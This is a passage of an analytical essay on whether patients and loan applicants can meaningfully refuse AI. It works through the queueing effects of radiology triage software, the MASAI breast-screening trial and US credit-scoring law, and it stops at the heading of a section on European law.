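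*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that individual choice is enough. It takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for a way of making big decisions, not for opting out. These decisions transform the person, are often irreversible and leave them with the thought of the life they did not choose. Someone who opts faces such a decision and makes it their own, while someone who drifts gets there by small steps without noticing the commitment. Ullmann-Margalit also used the term "converting", which in Ji's version means that coercion moves someone to a new outlook and overtakes their own agency.

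Ji argues that AI can make drifting or converting look like opting. A student who takes the top suggestion in a ranked list of careers seems to have chosen freely, but someone had already turned merit into a score, and the ranking made some futures look realistic and hid others. A longer list would not solve this, because the same system would rank it. Ji also finds the usual remedies too narrow. Human oversight focuses on the professional who uses the system, and recourse helps people reach a goal, such as admission to a course, but does not address how it became their goal. Ji wants institutions to be honest about what a system cannot predict, to fit its guidance to people's circumstances and to repair the damage when a recommended path fails after closing off others.

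This fits a careers service much better than a radiology queue. A patient waiting for a report has made no life-changing choice about the queue and usually does not know that software has reordered it, so there is no appearance of choice to mislead them. There might be if the hospital offered a form for refusing the use of AI output in one's own case, and patients signed it believing that AI would no longer affect their wait. Ji's paper supports the case for public control mainly by explaining why individuals are badly placed to question options that an institution has already arranged for them, though Ji does not propose putting deployment to a vote.

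A majority can still approve something that a minority has good reason to refuse. Suppose a triage tool works well for most patients, but nobody has tested it properly on people from one small ethnic group. Most of the public could approve it in good faith, but members of that group would still have the reason for refusing that Temsah and colleagues describe. Public pressure can also remove a tool that works. Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, under community pressure, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

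Mushkani and colleagues can answer that they want public control partly to protect minority values. But a small group with a seat on a council can still lose every vote. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* offers a more promising answer by treating affected groups as holders of rights and recognising several kinds of group right to contest AI. A group could then challenge a tool that the majority had approved, perhaps with evidence that no single member could have gathered. This would do little for a person whose objection nobody else shares, whereas an individual right to refuse would at least let that person act on it.

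### The facts each view depends on

A right to contest works only if people learn about a result, and get evidence about it, while somebody can still change it. The reviewer must also be able to restore what the person lost, which may be impossible if they lost time. If the aim is fewer mistakes overall, review must correct more mistakes than it adds. Huq's alternative does not rely on individuals noticing anything, but it assumes that auditors can measure a system's errors, including errors in cases that no person examined.

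The case for professional choice is strong if the clinician can change or ignore the software's output, but much weaker if a distant purchaser chose the software and it has already sorted the worklist. The case also assumes that refusals would take up enough staff time, or let through enough fraud, to harm other people. That argument is weak if few people refuse and staff can handle their cases by hand.

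Public control makes most sense if a system's effects are shared, so that one person cannot escape them alone. This is plausible for a queue but less clear for a credit score, which a lender might be able to leave out of one application without affecting anyone else's. Supporters also have to assume that a public body could change or stop a system after hospitals or lenders have built their routines around it.

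## Whether refusing AI changes a patient's place in the radiology queue

Radiology is a good test of how much refusing AI can achieve, because FDA researchers have used queueing theory to calculate how triage software affects every patient's wait. The FDA calls these products computer-aided triage and notification devices. It authorised the first one in 2018, for patients who might be having a stroke, and most later ones also look for a single condition.

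### How a scan gets its place

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, start from a department without AI. Radiologists there read scans in order of arrival, except that a doctor who is worried about a patient can ask for an immediate reading. Triage software adds some steps:

1. The scanner sends the finished images to the hospital's archive, and the scan joins the worklist.
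2. The software checks whether the scan is of a kind it can analyse, for example a CT scan of the head. It ignores the others.
3. It looks for its target condition and returns a positive or a negative result, often in less than a minute.
4. A positive scan moves ahead of all the scans without a flag. Flagged scans stay in order of arrival among themselves.
5. The radiologist reads the flagged scans and turns to the rest when none are left. Scans that a doctor has marked as emergencies still come before both.

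Scans without a flag all end up in the same group, which includes those the software classified as normal, those where it missed disease, and those it never analysed. If a patient refuses AI and the hospital keeps the scan away from the software, that scan will join this group too, unless there is a different rule for such cases.

The model assumes that a radiologist reading an unflagged scan will stop when a flagged one arrives and finish the unflagged scan later. Many devices are designed on that assumption, although some radiologists prefer to finish the scan they are reading.

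### What the flags do to waiting times

How far the unflagged scans fall back depends largely on how many scans the software flags. In the model, that share is:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The part before the plus sign covers patients who have the condition and get a flag, and the part after it covers false alarms.

In a hypothetical department, one radiologist takes 10 minutes on average to read a scan. Scans arrive at random, at an average of 4.8 an hour, so reading them fills 80% of the radiologist's time. One patient in ten has the condition the software looks for, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93.3%. Out of 1,000 scans, it flags 90 of the 100 that show the condition and about 60 of the 900 that don't, which is 15% of all scans.

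Without AI, the average wait is the reading time multiplied by 0.8 / 0.2, which comes to 40 minutes. The wait is this long even though the radiologist is free for a fifth of the day, because scans arrive at random and a queue builds up whenever several arrive close together.

With AI, flagged scans wait only for other flagged scans. They take up 12% of the radiologist's time, so their average wait is 10 × 0.12 / 0.88, or about 1.4 minutes. The other 88% is left for unflagged scans. Before AI, these scans took 50 minutes on average from arrival to the end of the reading, including 40 minutes of waiting. Now they take 50 / 0.88, or 56.8 minutes, including 46.8 minutes of waiting. That wait includes any time a scan sits half-read after the radiologist puts it aside.

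The average wait over all patients is still 40 minutes, since 15% of 1.4 plus 85% of 46.8 comes to 40. If all scans take equally long to read on average, the radiologist reads just as many in an hour whatever their order. The queue is therefore no shorter, and any time saved for some patients is added for others. In this example, 150 patients in every 1,000 save nearly 39 minutes each and the other 850 lose nearly seven. The average is also 40 minutes if radiologists finish the scan in hand before turning to a flagged one. Flagged patients then wait about 9 minutes and the others about 45.

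The average wait can change if some scans take longer to read than others. It would fall if quick scans went first, as Thompson and colleagues point out, and rise if slow ones did.

| Patient | Average wait in minutes |
|---|---|
| Anyone, before the hospital used AI | 40.0 |
| Flagged | 1.4 |
| Unflagged | 46.8 |
| Has the condition and accepts AI | 5.9 |
| Does not have the condition and accepts AI | 43.8 |
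| Refuses AI and joins the unflagged group | 46.8 |
| Refuses AI and moves up at random, at the flag rate | 40.0 |

This trade-off can be very worthwhile. Patients without the condition wait about four minutes longer, and those who have it wait 34 minutes less. For a blocked artery in the brain, the FDA researchers rely on a review of stroke trials in which treating patients 15 minutes sooner left about 4 in 100 of them less disabled. If the benefit grows in proportion to the time saved, treating patients 34 minutes sooner would help about 9 in 100.

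### Where a refuser would wait

Suppose a patient asks the hospital not to use the AI's output in their case, and the hospital puts the scan with the unflagged ones. The patient will wait 46.8 minutes on average, longer than before the hospital had any AI. If the patient has the condition, refusing adds about 41 minutes to the wait, because the software would probably have flagged the scan.

In this model, refusing in this way cannot shorten anyone's wait. A flag moves a scan up the queue, and an unflagged scan is treated the same as a refuser's. This is true even for the people Temsah and colleagues had in mind, who belong to groups that are scarce in the data behind a system. If the software caught only half of the cases in such a group, members with the condition would wait about 24 minutes on average if they accepted it and nearly 47 if they refused. They have a much better reason to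 refuse when the software's marks, or their absence, might change how the radiologist reads the scan.

A hospital could treat refusers more fairly by using a lottery to move their scans to the front of the queue at the same 15% rate at which the software flags everyone else's. Refusers would then wait 40 minutes on average, as they did before AI, and nobody else would wait longer than if the refusers had accepted AI. But because the lottery is random, refusers with the condition would also wait 40 minutes on average, compared with six if they had accepted. They would gain by refusing only if the software flagged fewer than 15% of cases like theirs.

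It seems reasonable to interpret a refusal as a request for the place in the queue the patient would have had without AI, with neither its harms nor its benefits. However, the hospital would find it awkward to explain to patients that it draws lots over their scans, and 85% of patients who refuse AI would lose the draw and wait the full 46.8 minutes.

A hospital could avoid the lottery by counting scans. When a refuser's scan arrives, the worklist would record how many scans are unfinished, and the radiologist would read the refuser's scan after finishing that many, whichever ones they turn out to be. Because the AI changes the order of the queue but not its length, the refuser would wait about as long as they would have without AI. Occasionally, a flagged patient would wait for one extra reading. Both methods follow from the arithmetic of the model, and a hospital would need worklist software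 that supports them.

Neither method accounts for how ill the refuser is. A doctor can do that by asking for an immediate reading, which in the model outranks any flag from the AI, so a refuser with obvious symptoms might do quite well. But Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* reports a warning from two Yale radiologists, Mahalingam and Davis, that departments can no longer rely on informal alerts. The staff who take the scans used to tell radiologists about urgent findings or patients who were visibly getting worse, they write, but workloads are growing and some radiologists work remotely. Such alerts would not help a refuser whose disease nobody suspected.

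### What refusal would cost in real hospitals

The disadvantage of refusing AI varies a great deal between real queues. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025), by the FDA group and radiologists at the University of Chicago, examines software that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. It compares 4,694 scans from before the hospital introduced the software with 6,558 from afterwards. During working hours, the average time to a first report on a scan that showed a clot fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 minutes to 42.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

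The study compared two periods, and the later one largely coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, so other things may have changed as well. The researchers also had to discard about a third of the scans they first identified, because the recorded times showed the report being finished before the scan. But their model, which used the department's own traffic and reading times, predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them. The pandemic is unlikely to have produced the same pattern by coincidence.

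According to the model, the saving nearly vanished at night because fewer scans arrived, so there was less of a queue to jump. The model also predicts that a fourth radiologist during the day would have almost eliminated the benefit, while with one fewer radiologist at night and only slightly different traffic, the software might have saved nearly an hour. A patient who refuses AI may therefore lose nothing at a well-staffed hospital but wait much longer at one with too few radiologists.

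The Chicago figures cover only patients who had a clot, and nobody measured what happened to the rest. Scans that showed a clot made up about 3 in 1,000 of everything those radiologists read. As a rough estimate, if the 22 minutes saved for each patient with a clot were added to the waits of all the others, each of the others waited about four seconds longer. False alarms would add a little to this. Patients cannot escape this part of upstream AI by refusing, since the flags are on other people's scans, but it hardly mattered in Chicago compared with the flag a patient could lose on their own scan.

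The example with a 15% flag rate is therefore closer to a worst case for other patients, and it applies to a department where the software analyses nearly every scan the radiologist reads. A hospital that wants to tell patients what refusing would mean should first check its flag rate across the whole worklist, which may be far lower than the rate among the scans the software analyses.

Results from earlier studies of the same condition vary widely. Thompson and colleagues cite one that found a non-significant saving of seven minutes and another that found a significant saving of 12. The largest effect was for clots found by chance on scans taken for other reasons. In one hospital, the median time to a report on these fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 (about two and a half hours), although a different study found no significant change. If the large figure is right, refusal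 is most dangerous for patients who don't suspect anything urgent and so have the least reason to think about the danger when they sign a form. Without AI, their scans would sit in a routine list for days.

Some radiologists doubt that triage software saves much time anywhere. Tanwar and Bodduluri, of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, argued in the debate that Radiology Business covered that long worklists are becoming rare because practices already provide round-the-clock cover. They also said the software had not sped up the detection of bleeding in the brain. If they are right about a particular hospital, its patients would lose almost no time by refusing the software, but the hospital would also have little reason to use it.

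A quicker report may not lead to quicker care, either. In the English trial of chest X-rays, prioritisation sped up the reports but not the diagnoses. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* gives median waits of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without for the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer. Woznitza, who led the trial, blamed the steps after the report, such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment. Only 172 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray. On this evidence, a patient who refused prioritisation would have waited little longer for a diagnosis.

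The trial provides less evidence about refusing the software's marks, because the hospitals kept those on every day of the study. In 53 patients with cancer, the software flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report did not mention an abnormality. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when the software and the radiologist both found something. Some of these patients might have been diagnosed sooner if someone had followed up the disagreement. Patients who keep their X-rays away from the software could not benefit from that kind of check, so they may lose more than their place in the queue.

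### Urgent conditions that no software looks for

AI triage can move patients back in the queue even if they haven't refused it. Mastrianni and colleagues extended the FDA model to departments with several triage devices and several diseases. In their simplest case, one radiologist reads brain scans that take 30 minutes each, and the software looks only for a blocked large artery. It does not look for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. At a load of 80%, with the software set to save the most time for patients with blocked arteries, patients with subdural bleeds waited up to 15 minutes longer than without AI. When the software gave more false alarms, the delay grew to about 50 minutes.

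In the model, buying a second device that flags subdural bleeds helped those patients with little loss to the others. The researchers then added patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain, which they ranked as more urgent than a subdural one. These patients waited substantially longer because no device flagged them. Their waits were similar whether the radiologist treated all flags alike or read the most urgent kind first, because unflagged scans came last under both rules.

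Refusing AI would not shorten the wait for patients with subarachnoid bleeds, because their delay comes from the flags on other people's scans. They would also lose the small chance of being moved up by mistake. In the model, the device that detects subdural bleeds sometimes flags a subarachnoid bleed in error. When the researchers made that device less specific, the delay for patients with subarachnoid bleeds eventually became a time saving.

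No one has yet checked the multi-device model against clinical records, and its main scenarios assume a single radiologist, which gives the largest possible delays. The subarachnoid example is also partly hypothetical, because the researchers took the accuracy of their subdural device from products that look for brain bleeds in general, and such a product might be designed to flag subarachnoid bleeds too. Regardless of these details, any urgent condition without a device has to wait behind the flagged ones. A hospital can address this by simulating a combination of devices before buying it, with software that the FDA researchers offer free. An individual patient has no comparable remedy, which supports the view that someone should make such decisions for the whole department.

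### When the software decides how many people look

In breast screening, however, the order in which radiologists read mammograms matters less than how many radiologists read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening, in which software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, or to the usual reading by two.

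In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe using software to score one group's mammograms from 1 to 10. The software was meant to give each score to about a tenth of the mammograms, so that only the tenth scoring 10 would go to two readers. Single and double readings had separate worklists, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read from the single list. Radiologists saw the score before they opened the image. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists read the image once before turning the marks on. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they were told to call the woman back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The software did not analyse the other group's mammograms at any point.

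In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 against 109,692). They nevertheless found more cancers with AI, 338 against 262, and the rate of false alarms was almost the same. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the kind that screening is supposed to find.

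The final results cover interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, which slightly overstates the result, since Gommers and colleagues give a range of uncertainty from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Together with the significant rise in sensitivity, this is strong evidence that having fewer human readers did not harm the women, and good evidence that the whole arrangement benefited them.

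Women learned about the trial from the invitation letter and a text message, and could opt out at the appointment and have the usual two readers instead. Of 106,106 women, 172 opted out, or about one in 600. In London, 43 women opted out of a study that went on to use the software on more than 9,000 cases, described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. These women were refusing to take part in research, so the numbers may not be a good guide to how many would refuse AI in ordinary screening.

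The 172 women in Sweden who refused AI had their mammograms read by two radiologists without it, whatever scores the software gave other women. This is close to a full human path, and it was possible because a mammogram's score determines how many radiologists read that mammogram and no other. Refusing AI in this kind of screening therefore restores the second reader that the software removed. In a triage queue, a patient who refuses still waits behind other people's flagged scans.

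Refusing AI requires a second human reader. The usual method took an average of 2.07 readings per woman, including meetings about difficult cases, and the AI-supported method took 1.15, so each refusal adds about 0.9 of a reading. If one woman in a hundred had refused in the AI group, the radiologists would have had about 490 readings to add to their 61,000, an increase of less than 1%. If all of them had refused, the work would have gone up by about 80%. A screening service can easily handle refusals as long as they stay rare, though it must still have radiologists available for a second reading.

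The trial also used two human readers when the software failed to process a mammogram, which happened in 342 cases. These failures led to more double readings than refusals did. Any service that relies on such software needs a plan for when it fails, and it could use the same plan for women who refuse.

A woman who refuses AI also runs a risk of roughly 1 in 700 that radiologists will miss a cancer they would have found with it, since screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the usual method found 5.0. A woman who objects only to losing the second reader could ask for one and keep the AI, which would add one reading if her mammogram scored 9 or below. MASAI did not test this combination. In the region where the trial took place, the second reader also sees the first one's assessment, so a woman who wanted an independent opinion would also have to ask for that to change.

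### What a hospital can honour

Patients can always leave the service, and MASAI showed that a hospital can also keep a patient's data away from the AI. Whether it does so depends on its policy. In September 2024, Yorkshire Imaging Collaborative's *Annalise AI training documents* told staff at a group of NHS trusts that "patients cannot opt out of the AI analysis" of chest X-rays, and gave the reason that the software would become part of standard care. But patients can refuse most standard care, and the software was not yet reordering the worklist, so a refusal would not have changed anyone's place in it. There may have been practical obstacles, but the document does not mention any.

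A hospital can also agree not to use the AI's output in a patient's case. This is straightforward in screening, because the patient gets a second reader. In a triage queue, the hospital should tell the patient that the scan will wait with the unflagged ones, probably for longer than if the patient had accepted the AI, unless a hospital rule compensates for this.

Another person can also redo the result, although this cannot make up for time lost in the queue. In Britain this would be a second human reading, because the health guidance body NICE says in its *Information for the public* that a professional will always review a chest X-ray as well as the software.

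The remaining wish is to be free of the effects of AI used on other people. In Swedish-style breast screening, a woman who refuses AI is already almost free of them. In a triage queue, refusers can be completely free of them only if prioritisation is switched off for everyone or refusers have their own worklist and radiologist. At the Swedish rate of refusal, the radiologist in the worked example would encounter one refuser in about 128 hours of work, so a separate radiologist would have almost nothing to do.

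Setting a refuser's place in the queue by counting the scans ahead of them gives them the wait they would have had without AI, and gives nobody a reason to refuse for the sake of speed. Reading refusers' scans at once would cause little delay, since there are so few refusers and each would hold up every waiting scan by only ten minutes. But patients would soon learn that refusing AI was the quickest way to get a report.

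## What a credit applicant would have to refuse

Refusing a credit score doesn't have to affect anyone else's application, so it should be easier than refusing triage in a radiology queue. But the applicant then has to persuade the lender to take a risk with less information.

### The models behind one application

In the United States, an application for a personal loan typically depends on software at six stages.

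| Stage | Who runs it | What the applicant knows | What refusing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for marketing offers | A credit bureau, using the lender's criteria | Only that an offer came | Stops offers that come from bureau lists |
| Identity and fraud checks | The lender or a supplier | Little about how they work | May end an online application |
| Credit score | A credit bureau, often with another company's formula | That the lender will probably check it | Leaves the application incomplete |
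| The lender's own model | The lender or a supplier | Often nothing before a rejection | Depends on the lender's policy |
| Cut-offs | The lender | Usually nothing | Requires a decision without the score |
| Referral to an underwriter | The lender, using the score | Often nothing | Requires a person to take the case whatever its score |

The first stage comes before anyone applies. A lender sets its requirements and asks a credit bureau, which keeps records of people's borrowing and repayment, for a list of people who meet them. Card issuers mailed more than 400 million offers a month in 2023 and 2024, nearly 30% of them to people with below-prime scores, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Facts Matter*. People the software leaves out get no letter telling them so. They may be unable to get some cards, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns in *What To Know About Prescreened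 Offers* that some may be available only through these offers.

This is also the stage with the clearest opt-out. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets people tell the bureaus to leave them off the lists (U.S. Code, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*). An opt-out made by phone or online lasts five years, and one made with a signed form is permanent. Of the five kinds of opt-out, this comes closest to keeping one's data away from the AI, though only for marketing. It does not provide a human alternative, because no employee then reviews the files by hand to decide who should get an offer.

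Mortgage applicants have recently gained stronger protection from unsolicited offers. When someone applied for a mortgage, credit bureaus used to sell that information to rival lenders, who then called and texted the applicant. National Mortgage Professional's *Trigger Lead Restrictions Begin As Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act Takes Effect* (2026) reports that since March 2026 a rival has needed either the applicant's consent or an existing relationship to buy this information. Hunton's *Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act Amends FCRA* explains that a current account at the rival bank counts as an existing relationship. Applicants no longer have to find a form to stop most of these calls. But the law only restricts who may use the data to sell them a loan, and doesn't change how their chosen lender scores them.

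Once an application arrives, software checks the applicant's identity. American banks must verify who their customers are, but they can do so from documents, so a branch could inspect a passport for someone who objects to the software. A lender that operates only online may not offer an alternative to the software.

Then the lender asks a bureau for the applicant's file and score. The FCRA allows the bureau to supply a report for a credit transaction without the applicant's separate written consent. Job applicants get more protection under the same statute. An employer generally has to tell them about the report in a separate document and get their written authorisation. If the employer plans to reject them because of the report, it must usually give them a copy first. Loan applicants normally learn about the report's role in the decision only after they have been rejected.

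Applicants can block the credit bureau from sharing their file by freezing it, which has been free under federal law since 2018. A freeze prevents the scoring, but it will usually end the application too, because the lender may treat the application as incomplete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on consumer credit, confirms in its *Comment for 1002.9* that a lender may deny an incomplete application when it lacks enough data to decide.

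The lender's own model adds facts such as income and existing debts to the bureau's data. Depending on the cut-offs, the lender then approves the application, rejects it or refers it to an underwriter, an employee who assesses applications. Neither the FCRA nor the main federal law on credit discrimination lets an applicant refuse any of this and still have the application considered.

### What the underwriter sees

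Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender's model gives each a score from 0 to 100. The software approves the 550 who score 70 or more, declines the 300 who score below 50, and sends the 150 in between to an underwriter. The lender can truthfully say that people decide its hard cases, even though the underwriter sees only 15% of applicants and the model's scores determine which ones.

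The underwriter approves 60 of the 150 and declines 90. In total, the lender has rejected 390 people, and no employee looked at the files of 300 of them, or 77%. The underwriter also has limited influence on the overall approval rate, which would be 70% if they approved all 150 and 55% if they approved none.

The lender could also raise the lower cut-off from 50 to 60. If 80 of the 150 middling applicants scored below 60, the software would decline them, and the underwriter would see only the other 70. The lender could still truthfully say "People decide our hard cases", but applicants couldn't tell from that how many cases count as hard.

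"Hard" also has a special meaning here, since the software refers cases with middling scores, which are not necessarily the ones a person would find difficult. Suppose a credit bureau confuses two people with similar names and puts a stranger's bankruptcy in an applicant's file, and the applicant scores 20. An underwriter might notice that the bankrupt person had a different middle name and lived in another state, but the software doesn't refer the file to an underwriter because 20 is not a middling score.

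Lenders do divide cases this way. The CFPB's commentary describes applications that fall into a "gray band" after scoring and then go to a person, as well as systems that automatically deny an application because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy. In some systems a person may review applications first, although the commentary does not indicate how common that is.

In the example, asking for a person to redo the decision would help some of the 300 applicants whom the software declined. If all of them asked, the underwriter would have 450 files instead of 150. The 550 approved applicants would gain nothing by asking, and refusing the model at the start would have put their approval at risk. Here too, most people would do better to see the result before objecting, if the lender allows it.

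### Reasons after a rejection

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender must report its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it rejects the applicant, it must give the main reasons or explain how to get them. These must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender rejected the application on the score alone, the reasons must come from the scoring system. If the score fell in a "gray band" between approval and rejection and an underwriter then rejected the application, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the underwriter's review.

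This helps applicants spot mistakes, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. It can write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to work out whether they moved too recently. The commentary also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If an applicant expressly withdraws in protest at the scoring, the lender no longer has to send even this notice.

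The CFPB's sample credit-scoring letter for lenders tells the applicant that information from a bureau influenced the decision "in whole or in part", and then that the bureau "played no part in our decision". Both statements can be true if only the lender makes the decision, but the wording understates the role of a score that may have settled the result. The European Union's highest court took a different approach to scoring in its SCHUFA judgment.

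For a few years, the CFPB also had guidance specifically on AI. In 2022 it warned lenders that they could not use complex algorithms that left them unable to give "specific and accurate reasons", as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that used AI but picked their reasons from the checklist in the sample letters, even when none fitted.

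Neither circular is still in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among nearly 70 documents the agency revoked that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The tracker's list of guidance still active in April 2026 includes nothing on AI denials. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. The description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the new number may be an error. Liput also runs a company that sells risk management services to lenders. Without the document itself, the article is weak evidence that the CFPB has restored its guidance.

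The withdrawals make less practical difference than they seem to, because they did not change the statutes, the regulations or the official commentary, as the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, points out. Even without the 2023 circular, a lender breaks the rules if it just ticks the nearest reason on the sample form. A lender that cannot explain its model's rejections therefore has the same legal problem as before. It may worry less about the CFPB, though, which has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since early 2025, according to Morgan Lewis.

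In April 2026, the CFPB made a larger change by removing disparate-impact claims from its ECOA regulation, effective July 21, 2026 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). Under the previous rules, people could use these claims to challenge a lending practice that applied to everyone alike but disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as members of one race. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a court to overturn the change.

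The change matters here because applicants can rarely see such a pattern from their own rejection, as in the iTutorGroup hiring case, and a letter giving the reasons for it would not reveal the pattern.

### Why a missing score counts against an applicant

Many people have no credit score to refuse. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) estimates that 2.7% of American adults, or 7.0 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record but no score, because the record showed no recent activity or held too little information. Together these groups made up about one adult in eight. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) still gives roughly the same numbers for the two groups, 7 million and 25 million, so they are the best current figures despite their age.

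Older estimates of the number of people without any credit record were much higher. The CFPB reported in 2015 that 11% of adults had been "credit invisible" in 2010, but Kambara's correction lowers that to 5.8%. The earlier data had left out people whose records contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so they were counted as having no record.

Whether someone has a score also depends on the scoring model. The CFPB calls these records "unscored" rather than "unscorable" because another company's model might produce a score from the same file. But a lender may not try another model, and the CFPB's sample rejection letters include "no credit file" and "limited credit experience" as standard reasons.

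A credit model has to handle missing data in some way. Suppose that 5% of a lender's past borrowers defaulted, but 12% of those without a credit file did. A model trained on their records may estimate a default risk close to 12% for every new applicant without a file. That estimate could be accurate for the group but far too high for a careful person who has always paid in cash. An applicant who withholds an excellent record will look the same as someone who has no file, unless the lender distinguishes between the two.

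An applicant who refuses to reveal a score may be worse off. In an invented example, five applicants have chances of default of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If none of them reveals a score, the lender has to treat each as a 6% risk, the average. The two safest can get better terms by revealing theirs, so they do. The average for the other three is now 8%, which gives the 6% applicant a reason to reveal as well. That leaves an average of 9%, so the 8% applicant follows, and the lender can conclude that the last one is the worst risk. Economists call this unravelling. It would be less complete in practice, because some safe borrowers would refuse on principle, but the lender could not easily tell them from the risky ones.

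A right to refuse scoring would therefore need a rule about what lenders may infer from a refusal. American law already has part of such a rule. The ECOA forbids lenders from discriminating against someone who has in good faith exercised a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act, which includes the FCRA. A lender therefore cannot penalize applicants for opting out of marketing lists. If Congress added a right to refuse scoring to the same Act, applicants who used it would have similar protection. But the lender would still need some other evidence that the applicant could repay.

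### What an underwriter costs

An underwriter can get that evidence from payslips, bank statements and rent records, but the time this takes adds proportionally more to the cost of a small loan than a large one. If an underwriter costs $60 an hour and spends two hours on a file, the assessment costs $120, which is 6% of a $2,000 loan but only 0.04% of a $300,000 mortgage. These figures are invented, but a difference like this may explain why a mortgage lender can afford to offer human review to anyone who asks, while a small-loan lender would have to charge noticeably more or turn the applicant away.

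The price of a loan also depends on which applicants ask for a human underwriter. If people who expect a low score from the software do so, more of the underwriter's borrowers may default. If the lender loses half of the balance on each default, it needs about 2% of the amount it lends to cover losses at a default rate of 4%, and 5% at a rate of 10%. Applicants who refused the software on principle would then pay more because of the other borrowers' defaults, unless the underwriter could tell who was likely to repay.

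Some people without credit scores can have their applications assessed by a person, but this often means a smaller loan. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers, has long required lenders to underwrite such applicants manually. Its standard rules for them normally limit monthly debt payments to 43% of income, while its automated system can approve some other borrowers above 50%. For someone who earns $5,000 a month, the difference between 43% and 50% is $350 a month, enough to repay about $58,000 of mortgage over 30 years at 6% interest.

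This is close to a human path, but it is for people the software cannot score. An applicant who has a score and objects to it would also need the lender to withhold that score from the underwriter.

### The lender's case for the score

Lenders argue that automated scoring has brought more people into the credit market. Kambara estimates that the share of adults with a score rose from 81.6% in 2010 to 87.5% in 2020, and *CFPB & Credit Invisibles* (2025), from the lenders' trade association AFSA, calls the trend encouraging. But a score does not guarantee a loan, and the figures do not show that better scoring caused the rise. Kambara notes that the share of households without a bank account fell over roughly the same period, which might explain part of the rise. The large number of card offers sent to people with low scores is also weak evidence for the lenders' claim, since it does not show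 how many of those people got affordable credit.

The argument about discretion has better support. The economists Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams studied an experiment that randomly assigned car loans to software or human underwriters. The software's loans earned about 10% more profit, and the difference was larger for complex loans. This casts doubt on the assumption that people are better at hard cases, though profit measures the lender's gain, not whether it treated borrowers fairly.

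The economists Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo examined recent American mortgage applications, for which lenders had both an automated recommendation and some discretion. Black and Hispanic applicants were rejected more often than white applicants, but differences in measured risk explained most of the gap. One or two percentage points remained, and at least part of that probably reflected risks missing from the data. So biased underwriters seem to explain less of the gap than earlier research suggested. The study took credit scores and debts as given, so it doesn't show that the scores themselves are fair. Some people may have low scores partly because of past discrimination.

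Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, also economists, studied the scores directly in 2021 and found that they predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because these applicants' files contain less information. In their model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone would roughly halve the gap in approval rates. Neither a fairer formula nor a human underwriter could achieve this using only the same thin files.

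Much of the current effort to help people with thin files therefore goes into collecting more data about them. The Federal Reserve's staff count 133 million adults, about half the total, among the groups most likely to benefit from "alternative data", which can include rent payments and bank transactions. An applicant who wants less software in the decision may not welcome this. A lender could let that applicant give the same records to an underwriter, who would read them without a score, but this would mean handing over at least as much private information as the model would need.

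## Whether the law treats upstream scoring as part of the decision

A lender can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that its underwriter made the decision, even if the applicant's score left the underwriter little to decide. The main legal rights to refuse automation, or to have a person review the result, apply to decisions about people, so organisations have a reason to describe their software as only preparing a decision that someone else makes. Europe's highest court has rejected that description for some credit scores. California has largely accepted it, and Colorado has accepted it for some uses of software but not others.

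### The European test

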